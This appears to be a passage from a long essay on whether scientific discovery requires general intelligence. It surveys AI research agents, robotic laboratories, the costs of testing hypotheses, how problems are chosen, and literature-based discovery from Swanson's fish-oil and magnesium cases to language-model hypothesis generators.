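Machine-learning research is the easiest test for an agent, because the agent can run every experiment itself. The best-known attempt is the AI Scientist from Sakana AI. Joeran Beel and two colleagues independently tested the 2024 version and found that 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors. It used simple literature searches to check whether ideas were new, and so described long-established techniques as novel. Its papers cited a median of five sources, and some had missing figures, invented numbers or the placeholder "Conclusions Here". But each paper cost only $6 to $15 and took about three and a half hours of human work, and the testers considered the system a leap forward.

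A later version no longer needed starting code from people, and Sakana described its results in *Nature* in March 2026. Sakana's staff picked three of the system's papers to submit to a workshop at a leading AI conference. The reviewers accepted one, which Sakana withdrew as planned. The Economist describes this as passing the first round of peer review for the conference, and reports that almost a third of the human-written papers failed at that stage, but workshops are much less selective than the main programme. The accepted paper reported that a method for improving how neural networks generalise had not worked. Sakana judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

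Trehan and Chopra's one successful paper also reported a negative result. It showed why a plausible way of detecting jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's safety training, fails. The conference accepted 48 of 254 submissions, and three of the paper's four reviewers, two of them AI systems, rated it a borderline accept. An agent can competently test a plausible idea, but most plausible ideas fail, so such agents may mostly produce negative results, which are useful to other researchers but seldom win prizes.

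Trehan and Chopra rated the AI's share of the experimental design, execution and writing at 95% or more. That figure measures the amount of work, and the human share consisted mostly of decisions. People narrowed more than 135 source papers to four ideas, after asking the researchers who wrote the underlying papers which ideas were feasible. They also stopped most of the failing experiments and edited the final text twice, partly to tone down overly optimistic claims. The agents made mistakes that a careful student would not, such as installing outdated software despite instructions to look for the newest version and losing track of settings they had chosen earlier. One draft read like a list of experiments because the agent had stopped consulting the files that explained the idea.

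These agents used models from 2025. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues ran a harder test with agents based on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. They gave the agents research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

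Two cases are very few, and the judges may have been hard to please because they had already answered the questions themselves. Still, Trehan and Chopra's agents mostly failed while carrying out the experiments, whereas those of Kirgis and colleagues carried them out but did not produce research that experts would accept. This is roughly what one would expect if the remaining difficulty lies in judgement, as Battleday and Gershman suggest, though the agents were given the questions and so did not face the whole of the hard problem.

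### Research that needs a laboratory

FutureHouse, Rodriques's laboratory, built Robin, which combines agents that search the literature with one that analyses data. People asked it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in older people. Robin proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina to clear the waste that light-detecting cells shed. It suggested an experiment and a set of drugs, people did the laboratory work, and Robin analysed the results. One compound, which blocks a family of enzymes called ROCK, increased the clearing. Robin then proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity and a second set of drugs. Ripasudil, already prescribed for glaucoma in Japan, did best in that set. The project took about two and a half months.

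FutureHouse said that nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease before. But other researchers had already treated the same type of retinal cell with ROCK blockers, and had tested one in animals against the wet form of macular degeneration. The new part was therefore matching one drug to one form of the disease. A specialist could reasonably call that a short step, though many useful drug discoveries are short steps. The more serious limit is that the evidence comes from cells in a dish, so it can't show much about whether ripasudil would save anyone's sight.

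Robin depended on people for all its physical work, but a new version of Eve does not. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has added language models and automated reasoning to the robot. The researchers supplied the genome and metabolism of brewer's yeast and the results of earlier studies. The system then chose questions, recommended experiments, evaluated the results and revised its understanding.

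In the system described in the group's 2025 preprint, a logic-based learning program found patterns in yeast data, and the language model turned them into hypotheses in a formal vocabulary, which reduced the number of incoherent ones. The experiments then found some new interactions. Glutamate, an amino acid, slowed yeast growth even more when combined with spermine, and another compound, aminoadipate, partly protected the cells from formic acid. These findings are small. The new Eve can investigate a wider range of questions than Adam, which could investigate only which gene makes a given enzyme, but it still works only on yeast. King says that people remain essential for setting priorities and judging the wider significance of results.

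In the most ambitious of these projects, in October 2026, Google DeepMind and the Polish company Molecule.one connected Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon to Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry system, which runs a robotic laboratory. The aim was a new "one-pot" reaction, in which all the steps take place in a single container. The proposed reaction removes a nitrogen atom from a molecule and joins two common building blocks with a bond between carbon atoms. Chemists often need such links when they make drugs.

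According to RBC-Ukraine, work began on 2 October, and the system had its idea within three days. It later took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments, which the chemists checked and adjusted. Most of the experiments failed when the robots ran them. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that the chemists traced the failure to two incompatible ingredients in nearly all the mixtures, a problem neither they nor the AI had noticed beforehand. A single experiment that left out one of these ingredients had worked, so the chemists and the AI replaced that ingredient and planned another round, in which 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In a final run, six of seven one-pot reactions worked.

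Inc. Russia reports a total of 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* identifies the catalogues as Enamine REAL and Freedom Space 5.0. A compound's absence from a catalogue shows that it is not on sale there, but a chemist may still have made it before, and its absence is not direct evidence of whether the reaction is new. Inc. Russia adds that the process uses a reagent more than ten times cheaper than a specialised alternative, but that nobody has yet shown that the process works on an industrial scale.

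The companies say that the system worked "near-autonomously", but accounts differ on what people asked it to do. According to UA.News, people picked the area and the system itself proposed removing the nitrogen atom. According to RBC-Ukraine, the researchers set that goal, so the system only had to find a route. The chemists also diagnosed the main fault, as Deep Blue's engineers had done between matches. Nobody ran the project without them, so it is unclear whether the system would have found the fault itself. The system also misread some of the scientific papers it cited, and RBC-Ukraine reports that it made up facts when analysing them. The researchers concluded that it is too early to give AI full control of experiments.

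### Compared with AlphaFold

AlphaFold's designers made nearly all the choices that came before the prediction. People have handed some of those choices over to the newer systems, but which ones varies by system.

| System | Who chose the problem | Who fixed the representation | What judged success | Breadth | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | People | People: amino-acid sequence in, atomic positions out | Laboratory structures that the contest had kept secret | Protein structure | Supplied the data, designed the system, interpreted the predictions |
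| The AI Scientist | People set the topic, the system chose the idea | Mostly people, through standard machine-learning tests | Test scores, then peer reviewers | Machine-learning research | Chose which papers to submit |
| Robin | People chose the disease, the system chose the mechanism and the drugs | The system, mostly in ordinary scientific language | Measurements on cells | Biomedicine, as far as its tools reach | Did all the laboratory work |
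| The 2026 Eve | People chose yeast, the system chose the questions | People, through a formal vocabulary | Measurements on yeast | Yeast biology | Supplied the knowledge, set priorities, judged significance |
| Gemini with Maria | People chose the area; accounts differ on the specific target | Mostly people, through established chemical notation and the laboratory's format | Measured products of reactions | Organic chemistry, with a general model in charge | Corrected the plan, found the main fault, helped redesign the experiments |

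Giving systems more choices has not yet produced more important results. AlphaFold is the only system in the table whose developers won a Nobel Prize for it, and it had the least freedom. The reason may be age more than design, since biologists have had years to find uses for AlphaFold and the other projects are recent. The problem also mattered, because protein structure was a famous question with a clear measure of success and decades of data, and few others are like it.

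None of the newer systems went far beyond a representation that its field already used. King writes that the insights of the 2024 AI Scientist stayed "largely incremental and tightly bounded by the initial code environment", and that producing a paper automatically is not the same as scientific insight. His criticism applies less to Robin, which linked a disease to a cell function and then to a drug, but biologists had already named the ideas it connected.

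### General models directing specialised tools

Gemini with Maria belongs to a growing class of hybrids, in which a general model directs specialised tools. *AI for Biologists* (2026) points out that an agentic system is not a model, since it coordinates a language model, the user and many tools. In one of its examples, the Virtual Lab, language-model agents playing a lead scientist and several specialists designed nanobodies, small proteins related to antibodies, against the virus that causes COVID-19. The agents planned the project and built their design process around existing specialised programs, including a version of AlphaFold.

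Molecule.one had tried the same arrangement earlier in 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, as R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* describes. The model proposed working on a Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that joins a carbon ring to a nitrogen atom, and suggested that adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO would help. Maria ran 10,080 reactions. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. Chemists then repeated the reaction by hand on 14 pairs of starting materials and got better yields for 11. Piotr Byrski, who runs Molecule.one, said that a search of the standard chemical database and four outside chemists had supported the claim that the result was new.

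The model came up with the topic of this project, but people helped choose it over the model's other ideas. OpenAI had asked for an improvement to any of several types of reaction, and its account says that people selected which of the system's proposals to test. People also wrote the prompts that steered and graded the proposals. The final result therefore does not show whether the model also made many poor suggestions.

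A test that Google ran in November 2026 shows more clearly how much each half of a hybrid contributes. KultureGeek's *Gemini s'invite au laboratoire pour aider les chimistes à identifier les molécules* describes a set of tools that lets Gemini identify molecules from their mass spectra. The tools take candidate structures from databases and, much as DENDRAL did, test them against the measurements. Google tried three of its models on 100 compounds, with three attempts each. The models named the right compound about 97% of the time with the tools and online databases, and less than 4% of the time without them.

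All 100 compounds were already in the databases, so the task was to find the right entry. The test also removed the tools and the databases together, so it cannot show which mattered more. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a lighter, less capable model, did about as well as the top models once it had the tools. For a task that chemists understand this well, the model using the tools seems to need only modest ability. Choosing a reaction worth improving is harder, and a better model may well make a difference there.

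Molecule.one claims that Maria predicts reaction outcomes up to three times more accurately than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The company sells Maria and so has an interest in the comparison, but the claim is plausible because its laboratory generates data on reactions, including many that fail, and language models are seldom trained on such data.

Hybrids make the original question harder to settle. Suppose that a successor to Gemini and Maria made a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize without human help. Defenders of specialised systems could say that the discovery depended on Maria, while defenders of the necessity claim could say that it depended on the general model, which by then might be generally intelligent. Researchers could test this by replacing one part at a time, as Google did by accident in its test. If a modest model that clearly lacked general intelligence could make a great discovery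 by directing good tools, the necessity claim would be false, even if no specialised tool could have made the discovery alone. If the discoveries improved as the directing model became more general, that would support the prediction that a general system will make such a discovery first.

People also disagree about whether hybrids will last. King thinks they will, and describes a complete AI scientist as a federation of modules, because neural networks alone cannot guarantee valid logic or keep a faithful record of where each conclusion came from. Chen's bet implies that larger general models will gradually take over what the tools do. Chess offers some support for King's view. Stockfish, the conventional program that AlphaZero beat, became much stronger after its developers added a small neural network to its fast search in 2020.

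The tools add skill and also let the system check whether it is right. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, write that agents are most efficient when people can check the result against a criterion fixed beforehand, and that systems made of validated modules are easier to verify. A measured yield or a matching spectrum is such a criterion, but Lavoisier had none when he began to weigh gases.

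## The features that separate discovery from chess, translation and vision

The rules of chess provide a fixed criterion of success. Kitano, who draws much of his confidence from games, lists three ways in which science is harder. A game has a finite number of positions, about 10^170 in Go, whereas the space of hypotheses is open-ended and possibly infinite. Coordinates describe a Go position exactly, but scientific knowledge and data are often vague or wrong. Testing a hypothesis usually requires an experiment, which takes far more time and money than determining who won a game. Kitano thinks better technology can make all three differences manageable.

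Three more differences matter at least as much. A chess player starts with the board and pieces already defined, but a scientist may have to invent the terms for stating a problem. Someone also has to choose the problem. A machine that learns from examples has very few major discoveries to learn from.

The table compares seven tasks on all six features. Its entries for vision cover only naming the main object in a picture.

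| Task | Possible answers | Descriptions | Testing one answer | Representation | Choice of problem | Examples to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Finite | Exact | Almost free | Comes with the rules | Comes with the game | Unlimited, through self-play |
| Translation | Open-ended | Inexact | Slow if people judge it, cheap against existing translations | Words supplied, meanings learned | Made by whoever wants the text | Millions of translated sentences |
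| Vision | A fixed list of labels | Inexact | Cheap against labels that people added | Pixels supplied, features learned | Made by the designers | 1.2 million pictures in the ImageNet contest |
| Protein structure prediction | Vast, but all of one form | Measured, with small errors | Cheap against known structures, slow for a new one | Chosen by the designers | Made by the designers | About 170,000 structures |
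| Formal proof | Infinite, in an exact language | Exact | Seconds | Usually supplied, though a hard proof may need new definitions | Usually a statement that people want proved | Many proofs, and machines can generate more |
| Laboratory biology | Open-ended | Inexact | Days to months | Partly supplied | Mostly made by people | Many ordinary results, few great ones |
| New physical theory | Open-ended | Inexact at first | From a few weeks' calculation to decades | May need replacing | Part of the work | A handful |

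### What translation and vision already lacked

Two of Kitano's differences also separate translation from chess. No exact rules determine which translation is correct, and two good translators seldom produce the same page. The possible answers are also practically endless, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of twenty words, nearly all of them nonsense. Similarly, in vision, nobody could write down exact rules for which patterns of pixels make a cat. Machines got around both difficulties by learning from examples that people had produced, so neither an open-ended set of answers nor a lack of exact rules requires general intelligence by itself.

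Formal proof supports the same conclusion about open-ended spaces. The number of possible proofs is infinite, but software such as Lean can check any one of them.

Open-endedness also varies within a science. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* describes three biomedical tasks for Google's hypothesis-generating system. It classes the unknowns as "constrained" for finding new uses for existing drugs, "large" for finding new treatment targets, and "vast and dynamic" for explaining how gene transfer evolves. A system that can state more kinds of hypothesis is better suited to a wider space, and general-purpose models already have considerable breadth of this kind.

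Errors in the data do more harm in science than in translation. A few bad sentences among millions hardly matter, but a faulty measurement may be the only evidence on some point. Repeating experiments and carefully recording their conditions would help, but doing so requires money and robots.

A new physical theory can sometimes be tested with only a calculation. In November 1915 Albert Einstein checked general relativity this way against an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859. Other tests of the theory took much longer. Astronomers measured the bending of starlight during an eclipse in 1919, and physicists first detected gravitational waves in 2015. Testing is a smaller obstacle to finding such a theory than the lack of examples and of a suitable representation.

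The Nobel committees have awarded only about 350 prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine since 1901, each for a different discovery. People can learn from so few examples partly because they are good at unfamiliar tasks, which is part of what general intelligence means. The shortage therefore gives some support to the claim that discovery requires general intelligence. But a machine could train on ordinary discoveries, which are plentiful. Simon thought great and routine research relied on the same kinds of search, so he would have expected skill at routine research to carry over to great research, though nobody has shown that it does.

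Discovery systems that use robots still need a representation. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey, discusses systems such as BacterAI, which chose culture conditions for microbes, measured their growth with robots and derived readable rules from the results. The survey notes that even a system that starts with no measurements can have its search defined by the interventions available to it. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* calls the representation of knowledge a persistent bottleneck, and treats discovering new representations as a separate level of work, beyond extracting information and speeding up existing procedures. This level may be where discovery needs general intelligence, because a new representation can mean replacing a science's basic categories, which more data or money would not obviously achieve.

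### What a test costs

In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (August 2026), Zitnik contrasts testing in mathematics and program search with testing in biomedicine. In mathematics and program search, a computer can check a candidate at negligible cost, often as soon as a program produces it. Methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have therefore improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, so a system has to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy results.

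AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses cheap tests to search for programs. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs, each of which encodes a possible solution. An evaluator, which the user typically writes, gives each program a score, such as the density of a packing. A language model then writes variations on some of the better programs, and the cycle repeats. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports that FunSearch, an earlier system of this kind, went through 2 million programs for a single mathematical construction at a computing cost of $800 to $1,400, or less than a tenth of a cent per program.

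Laboratory tests can be cheap by biology's standards and still cost thousands of times more. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026) had AI agents design aptamers, short strands of DNA that stick to a particular protein. They chose aptamers because a supplier can make the DNA directly. Testing designed proteins takes three to six weeks a round, because a laboratory must first make a gene, put it into cells, grow them and purify the protein. A round of about 1,000 aptamers took ten days and cost about $3 per candidate.

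Robots can speed up other kinds of experiment. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to the robotic laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, to find a cheaper mixture for making proteins outside living cells. The system tested 29,527 mixtures in six months and cut the cost of a standard protein from $698 to $422 a gram. OpenAI says such laboratories can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens.

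The next table applies these figures to a month's work, for illustration only. The $9,000 is what three rounds of aptamers would cost. The checking time for proofs and the number of proteins per round are assumptions.

| Setting | Basis | Candidates in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Program search | $9,000 of computing at FunSearch's cost | 13 to 22 million |
| Formal proof | One computer checking a proof every five seconds | About 500,000 |
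| Protein-making mixtures | The robotic laboratory's average rate | About 4,900 |
| Aptamers | Three ten-day rounds of 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Designed proteins | 100 designs a round, three to six weeks a round | About 70 to 140 |
| A protein structure by crystallography | One team, several months per structure | Less than one |

Program search tests several thousand times as many candidates per dollar as the aptamer laboratory. The crystallography row is based on Duraisamy (2025), who writes in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* that one such experiment might take months and cost thousands of dollars.

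Some verdicts are also more informative than others, which the counts don't reflect. In the second aptamer round, 72 of the 89 molecules that stuck to the target protein myoglobin in one comparison also stuck to something else. The agents found that nearly all of these shared one folded shape, and designed mostly other shapes for the third round. The share of new designs that bound to myoglobin rose from 3.7% to 33.5%. Smith and colleagues' measurements were noisy at first. Results for identical mixtures on the same plate varied by more than 40%, and people had to change some of the stock solutions.

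Computer predictions would be a cheap substitute for experiments if they were accurate enough. Cutts and colleagues tried 12 measures from existing software on the third round of myoglobin designs. Ten did about as well as chance, or worse, at predicting which designs would bind. The two useful ones measured how stably the DNA folds, without considering the protein. AlphaFold's success shows that prediction can replace many slow experiments, but only where laboratories have already produced plenty of data.

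A better generator can also reduce the number of tests. *The Little Scientist* describes an agent that predicts why a change should help and studies its failures. It produced a top-ranked result on its benchmark with 2,100 calls to language models. FunSearch worked on a different problem, so the comparison is rough, but an aptamer laboratory could test 2,100 candidates in a month. Fewer model calls would not help a laboratory that still had to run many tests. *X-evolve* (2025) needed only about 10,000 calls because each one produced a family of solutions, but it still had to evaluate many of them.

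Running experiments is mostly a matter of money and robots. Kitano cites an analysis of 1,628 papers which found that commercially available robots could automate 86–89% of the experimental protocols in them. Robots cannot make cells grow faster, so a system that does biology research has to choose its tests well. But choosing tests well within a fixed problem does not require general intelligence, since the retinal-cell robot that Kitano cites did it with a statistical model.

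### Who chooses the problem

The choice of problem also matters more when testing is expensive. A system that can run millions of nearly free tests can try unpromising questions, but one limited to 3,000 tests a month can try few of them. Kitano suggests that a machine could take its questions from published papers, get them from people or generate them at random.

Random exploration requires money but no judgement until the results arrive. Somebody then has to pick out the results that matter, because a proof checker accepts both 2 + 2 = 4 and a great theorem. In biology, where each test costs far more than checking a proof, random exploration can at most supplement a planned programme.

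A machine might instead learn to estimate importance. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period, to tell from the titles and abstracts which paper had more citations. One model's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model without this training. On papers published in 2025, after the training period, the trained model scored 83.1%. This kind of judgement evidently does not require general intelligence.

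Citations are a poor measure of lasting importance, however. Kitano warns that they may favour short-term popularity, and the 2025 papers had little time to collect any. Abstracts also usually report findings, whereas a scientist has to choose a problem before knowing the answer. Bisht and colleagues propose public reviews of research proposals as better training material, because they record experts' judgements before anyone has run the experiment.

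*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice directly. Language-model agents were given the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025, and more than 90,000 of their proposals were compared with human papers published in 2026. The proposals scored about 18% as high on matching the papers' ideas as the papers scored on matching one another. The comparison favours people, who could read one another's work during the year, and the six models included lightweight ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5. It also rewards agreement with the field, so a scientist who broke with his field, as Lavoisier did, might have scored badly. But experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human paper, which suggests that most of the unmatched proposals were not overlooked opportunities.

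The agents matched people's problems and motivations far more often than their concrete approaches and research plans. In these fields, finding a worthwhile direction seems easier for a language model than working out how to pursue it. This counts against the view that choosing the problem is the main obstacle, though all four fields have many published problems.

The remaining option is to leave the choice to people. Zitnik does so for experiments, and Duraisamy argues that human judgement should be a permanent part of any discovery system, because experiments and simulations give ambiguous results and somebody has to decide what is worth pursuing. But people face the same ambiguity, and Duraisamy's further claim that people have an insight no computation can supply relies on a disputed argument by the physicist Roger Penrose. The case for human choice is stronger as a matter of values,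 since people will pay for the research and live with its results.

A discovery can be just as much the machine's when people set the goal. Kitano thinks an AI scientist could be told to find a way to turn one type of body cell into another, but that "cure cancer" would be too abstract, at least at first. The cell problem is close to the one Yamanaka won his Nobel Prize for solving. If a specialised system solved a comparable problem from a single sentence, choosing its own sub-questions and experiments, it would have worked at about Level 4 on King's scale. A defender of the necessity claim would have to argue that the person who wrote the sentence had done the hardest part.

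## Generating hypotheses from published papers

Once someone has chosen a problem, they need a hypothesis worth testing, and published papers are the easiest place to look for one. Literature-based discovery forms new hypotheses by linking published findings that nobody had connected. Its first tools did little more than compare lists of words, so it shows how far a very narrow method can go with one step of a discovery.

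### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Don Swanson of the University of Chicago started the field in 1986. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* notes that he was a mathematician and information scientist rather than a physician. His first case was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers close up. Some papers reported that patients had unusually viscous (thick) blood and platelets that clumped easily. Others reported that eicosapentaenoic acid, a fatty acid in fish oil, reduced both the viscosity and the clumping. Swanson combined these findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

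The pattern later became known as the ABC model. A is fish oil, C is Raynaud's, and B is anything that links them, such as blood viscosity. If A affects B, and B affects C, then A may affect C. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) say in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* that scientists miss such links because they cope with the growth of research by splitting into specialties. The two looked for pairs of literatures that never cited each other and that other papers had seldom or never cited together. Their idea that published knowledge exists apart from anyone's mind, and so can contain things that nobody knows, comes from Karl Popper, whose philosophy Deutsch also follows.

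Two years after Swanson's proposal, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reported a trial by researchers at Albany Medical College. They randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, then timed how long cold took to stop the blood flow in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. The benefit appeared only in primary Raynaud's, the form not caused by another disease. Of the patients with this form who had an attack in the first test, 5 of 11 on fish oil later had none, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. The researchers gave a p-value of 0.05 for that difference, but Fisher's exact test, which suits groups this small, gives about 0.16, so the trial was encouraging but far from conclusive.

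Swanson's *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989) cited the trial as support for his method. The trial's abstract doesn't mention him, and the hypothesis there rests mainly on how fish oil helps blood vessels respond to a poor blood supply. The Albany team may therefore have had the idea independently. That wouldn't weaken the evidence for fish oil, but it would suggest that medical researchers were already close to making the connection.

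### Magnesium and migraine

In 1988 Swanson published a second case, with eleven separate links between magnesium deficiency and migraine. One was spreading depression, a wave of reduced activity that moves across the surface of the brain. It may play a part in migraine, and magnesium can inhibit it. Another was epilepsy, which researchers had associated with migraine and had studied using magnesium-deficient rats. Swanson analysed 65 articles on migraine and 63 on magnesium, and neither group cited the other.

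Finding eleven links matters because each one is weak on its own. Suppose each half of a link has an even chance of being true. A whole link then has a 25% chance, but if the eleven are independent, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.75¹¹, or about 96%. Real links share evidence and assumptions, so the true figure would be lower. A link may also hold without having much effect on patients.

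By 1996, more than a dozen research groups had reported that migraine patients had low magnesium or improved when they took supplements. A 2012 American guideline rated magnesium "probably effective" for preventing migraine. But a few earlier articles had already connected magnesium directly with migraine, so the idea was not entirely new.

### The search procedure

Swanson and Smalheiser turned the method into a program called Arrowsmith. It runs a "closed" search, in which the user names both A and C, and the program looks for the links between them:

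1. Search a medical database for articles on A and for articles on C.
2. Read any articles that cover both, since these may already answer the question.
3. List the words and phrases that appear in titles from both sets, and remove those on a "stoplist" of uninformative words.
4. Rank the remaining B-terms.
5. Read the titles behind each B-term and decide whether they suggest an argument from A to C.

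The program handles the third and fourth steps, and a person does most of the rest. For the ranking, Swanson, Smalheiser and Torvik, in *Ranking Indirect Connections in Literature-Based Discovery* (2006), used the subject headings that human indexers assign to medical articles. They gave each B-term the weight

w = 100 × n_com / (n_AB × n_BC)

where n_AB and n_BC are the numbers of A-articles and C-articles with that term in the title, and n_com is the number of subject headings the two groups share. A term found in two magnesium articles and three migraine articles that share three headings would score 100 × 3/6 = 50. A vague term found in 40 of one and 50 of the other, with 20 headings in common, would score only 1.

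They tested this on the migraine case. The program found 1,410 B-terms, of which 43, or about 3%, pointed to the eleven links. Removing every term with a weight below 1 cut the list to 466 and kept, on average, 88% of the useful terms for each link. They also found that unrelated sets of articles, collected using neutral words such as "including" and "better", shared about three times as many terms as the magnesium and migraine articles did, so a long list of shared terms is not evidence of a meaningful connection.

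An "open" search is much harder because the user names only the disease. The program collects the disease's B-terms, searches for other topics linked to each one, discards topics that articles already connect with the disease, and ranks the rest. If a disease has 200 B-terms and each leads to 200 topics, there are 40,000 paths, and adding one more link at the same rate would make eight million. The number of possible pairs also grows faster than the literature, because n topics make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For example, 10,000 topics make about 50 million pairs, and doubling the topics roughly quadruples the pairs.

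Swanson's discoveries rank poorly in such searches. Jonathan Wren, in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (2004), ranked topics by how many links they shared with the starting disease. Fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's, and magnesium came 166th for migraine. A 2014 study, *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery*, used records from before 1986 and tried two ranking rules. Fish oil came 141st under one and 128th under the other. After a trained classifier and a further filter removed most of the linking terms, it rose to 80th and 45th, respectively.

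Kitano would deal with long lists by testing as many hypotheses as possible. Giving each of the first 1,025 candidates for Raynaud's a trial the size of the Albany trial would take 32,800 patients. Laboratory tests would cost less, but a person or a program would still have to choose which candidates to test.

### Who did the choosing

Swanson did this work himself in 1986, analysing the titles by hand, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (2019). Accounts differ on how he reached the hypothesis. *EpiphaNet* describes a search that began with Raynaud's, moved to the properties of blood and ended at fish oil, whereas Wren says that Swanson did not use open search in either case. If he already had fish oil in mind, the search supplied only the argument for the hypothesis.

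Arrowsmith later automated part of the choice by proposing candidates for A, which Swanson and Smalheiser described as a computer-assisted way of discovering problems. The user still picked the disease, selected one candidate from the list and judged whether the titles made sense together. Swanson and Smalheiser thought this judgement needed a high level of subject expertise, which is slightly surprising given Swanson's own background, though he evidently learned enough from reading to manage it.

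King therefore seems right to call the method machine-assisted. On his scale of autonomy, Arrowsmith would be at Level 1, since it did one bounded task that a person set and whose result a person interpreted. The migraine test shows that a program with no understanding of medicine can list words that point to a useful hypothesis. The test is weak evidence that such a program could find a hypothesis alone, because Swanson had already worked out the eleven arguments by analysing the articles himself.

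### Tests against later discoveries

For years, researchers tested new methods by trying to repeat Swanson's discoveries. Gordon and Lindsay (1996) recovered the link between Raynaud's and fish oil from word counts. *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* (2015) used three of Swanson's cases, and one closed experiment used both "Raynaud's disease" and "fish oil" as search terms.

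Rediscovery is a weak test because the developers know the answer and can adjust their methods until it appears. For example, one of Arrowsmith's stoplists, with 9,500 words, was based partly on judgements about earlier searches. Wren also objected that testing a system against Swanson's findings assumes he found the right connections, when others on the system's list may be just as good. Swanson and his co-authors called their ranking results suggestive rather than definitive because they had tested only the migraine case.

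A time-split evaluation is better. Researchers give the system only papers published before a certain date and compare its hypotheses with later ones. Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory did this in 2019 with word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words. They trained a small neural network on about 3.3 million abstracts, mostly about materials, adjusting 200 numbers for each word so that they helped to predict the words around it. Words that appear in similar contexts therefore get similar lists. The similarity of two lists, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

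cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The team ranked materials by their similarity to the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. A material could rank highly without ever having appeared beside that word, if it often appeared near related terms such as "band gap". The network was combining many B-terms at once without anyone having to name them. The researchers repeated the ranking several times, each time using abstracts up to a later year. Their top 50 predictions were, on average, eight times as likely as randomly chosen unstudied materials to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. One of the best thermoelectrics known in 2019, a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium, would have been among the top five predictions four years before anyone reported it in 2012.

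This was an impressive result for a method that used only information about which words occur together. But something can be studied without working well, and people had chosen the property to look for.

### Language models

Language models can read whole arguments, a task Arrowsmith left to its users, but without guidance they can propose hypotheses that the literature does not support. *HypER* (2025) describes a small model trained to follow chains of reasoning between scientific abstracts and to base its hypotheses on chains that passed a check. This combines a language model with the explicit links of the older method. Robin and Google's Co-Scientist also draw hypotheses from papers, as part of a longer process.

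Time-split tests are harder to run on language models, because a model may have read the later papers in training. *BioDisco* (2025) built its system on GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in June 2024, gave it only earlier literature, and tested whether it could predict later findings. It also had nine researchers in cardiovascular disease and immunology rate the system's hypotheses. *HindSight* (2026) used papers from after June 2023 to test a model whose training data ran to December 2023. It describes the six months as a safety margin, but they are an overlap, so the model could have seen papers from the first fifth of the 30-month period it was supposed to predict.

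The *HindSight* procedure converts each idea and each later paper to a list of numbers and counts a match when their similarity passes a threshold. A low threshold would count vague ideas as matches, while a high one could miss a paper that states the same idea in different words.

*Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (2026) reports a more careful test. Its system read the literature on each topic in two-month batches and updated its hypotheses as it went. The researchers tested the hypotheses only against papers published after the models' training data ended, and had models from a different company judge the matches. A stronger model then checked the matches against a higher standard. The system anticipated later work on 36 of 50 topics, compared with 15 for another method, and used 91% less text. Its hypotheses appeared an average of about 404 days before the papers they matched.

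In one match, a system working from papers published before November 2024 proposed a way to keep a language model's training stable when the model learns from human preferences. A paper combining the same three components appeared 15 months later. The hypothesis drew on four papers, and the researchers behind the later paper were probably reading much the same literature. The system usefully anticipated a step its field was about to take, but a specialist might have predicted it too.

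A count of covered topics also does not show how many other hypotheses failed. A match proves only that somebody pursued a similar idea, and that idea may be false. Like the *IdeaTaste* comparison, the measure penalises the most original ideas. A high score is therefore better evidence that a system can do ordinary research than that it could make a Nobel-level discovery.

### Errors and missing concepts

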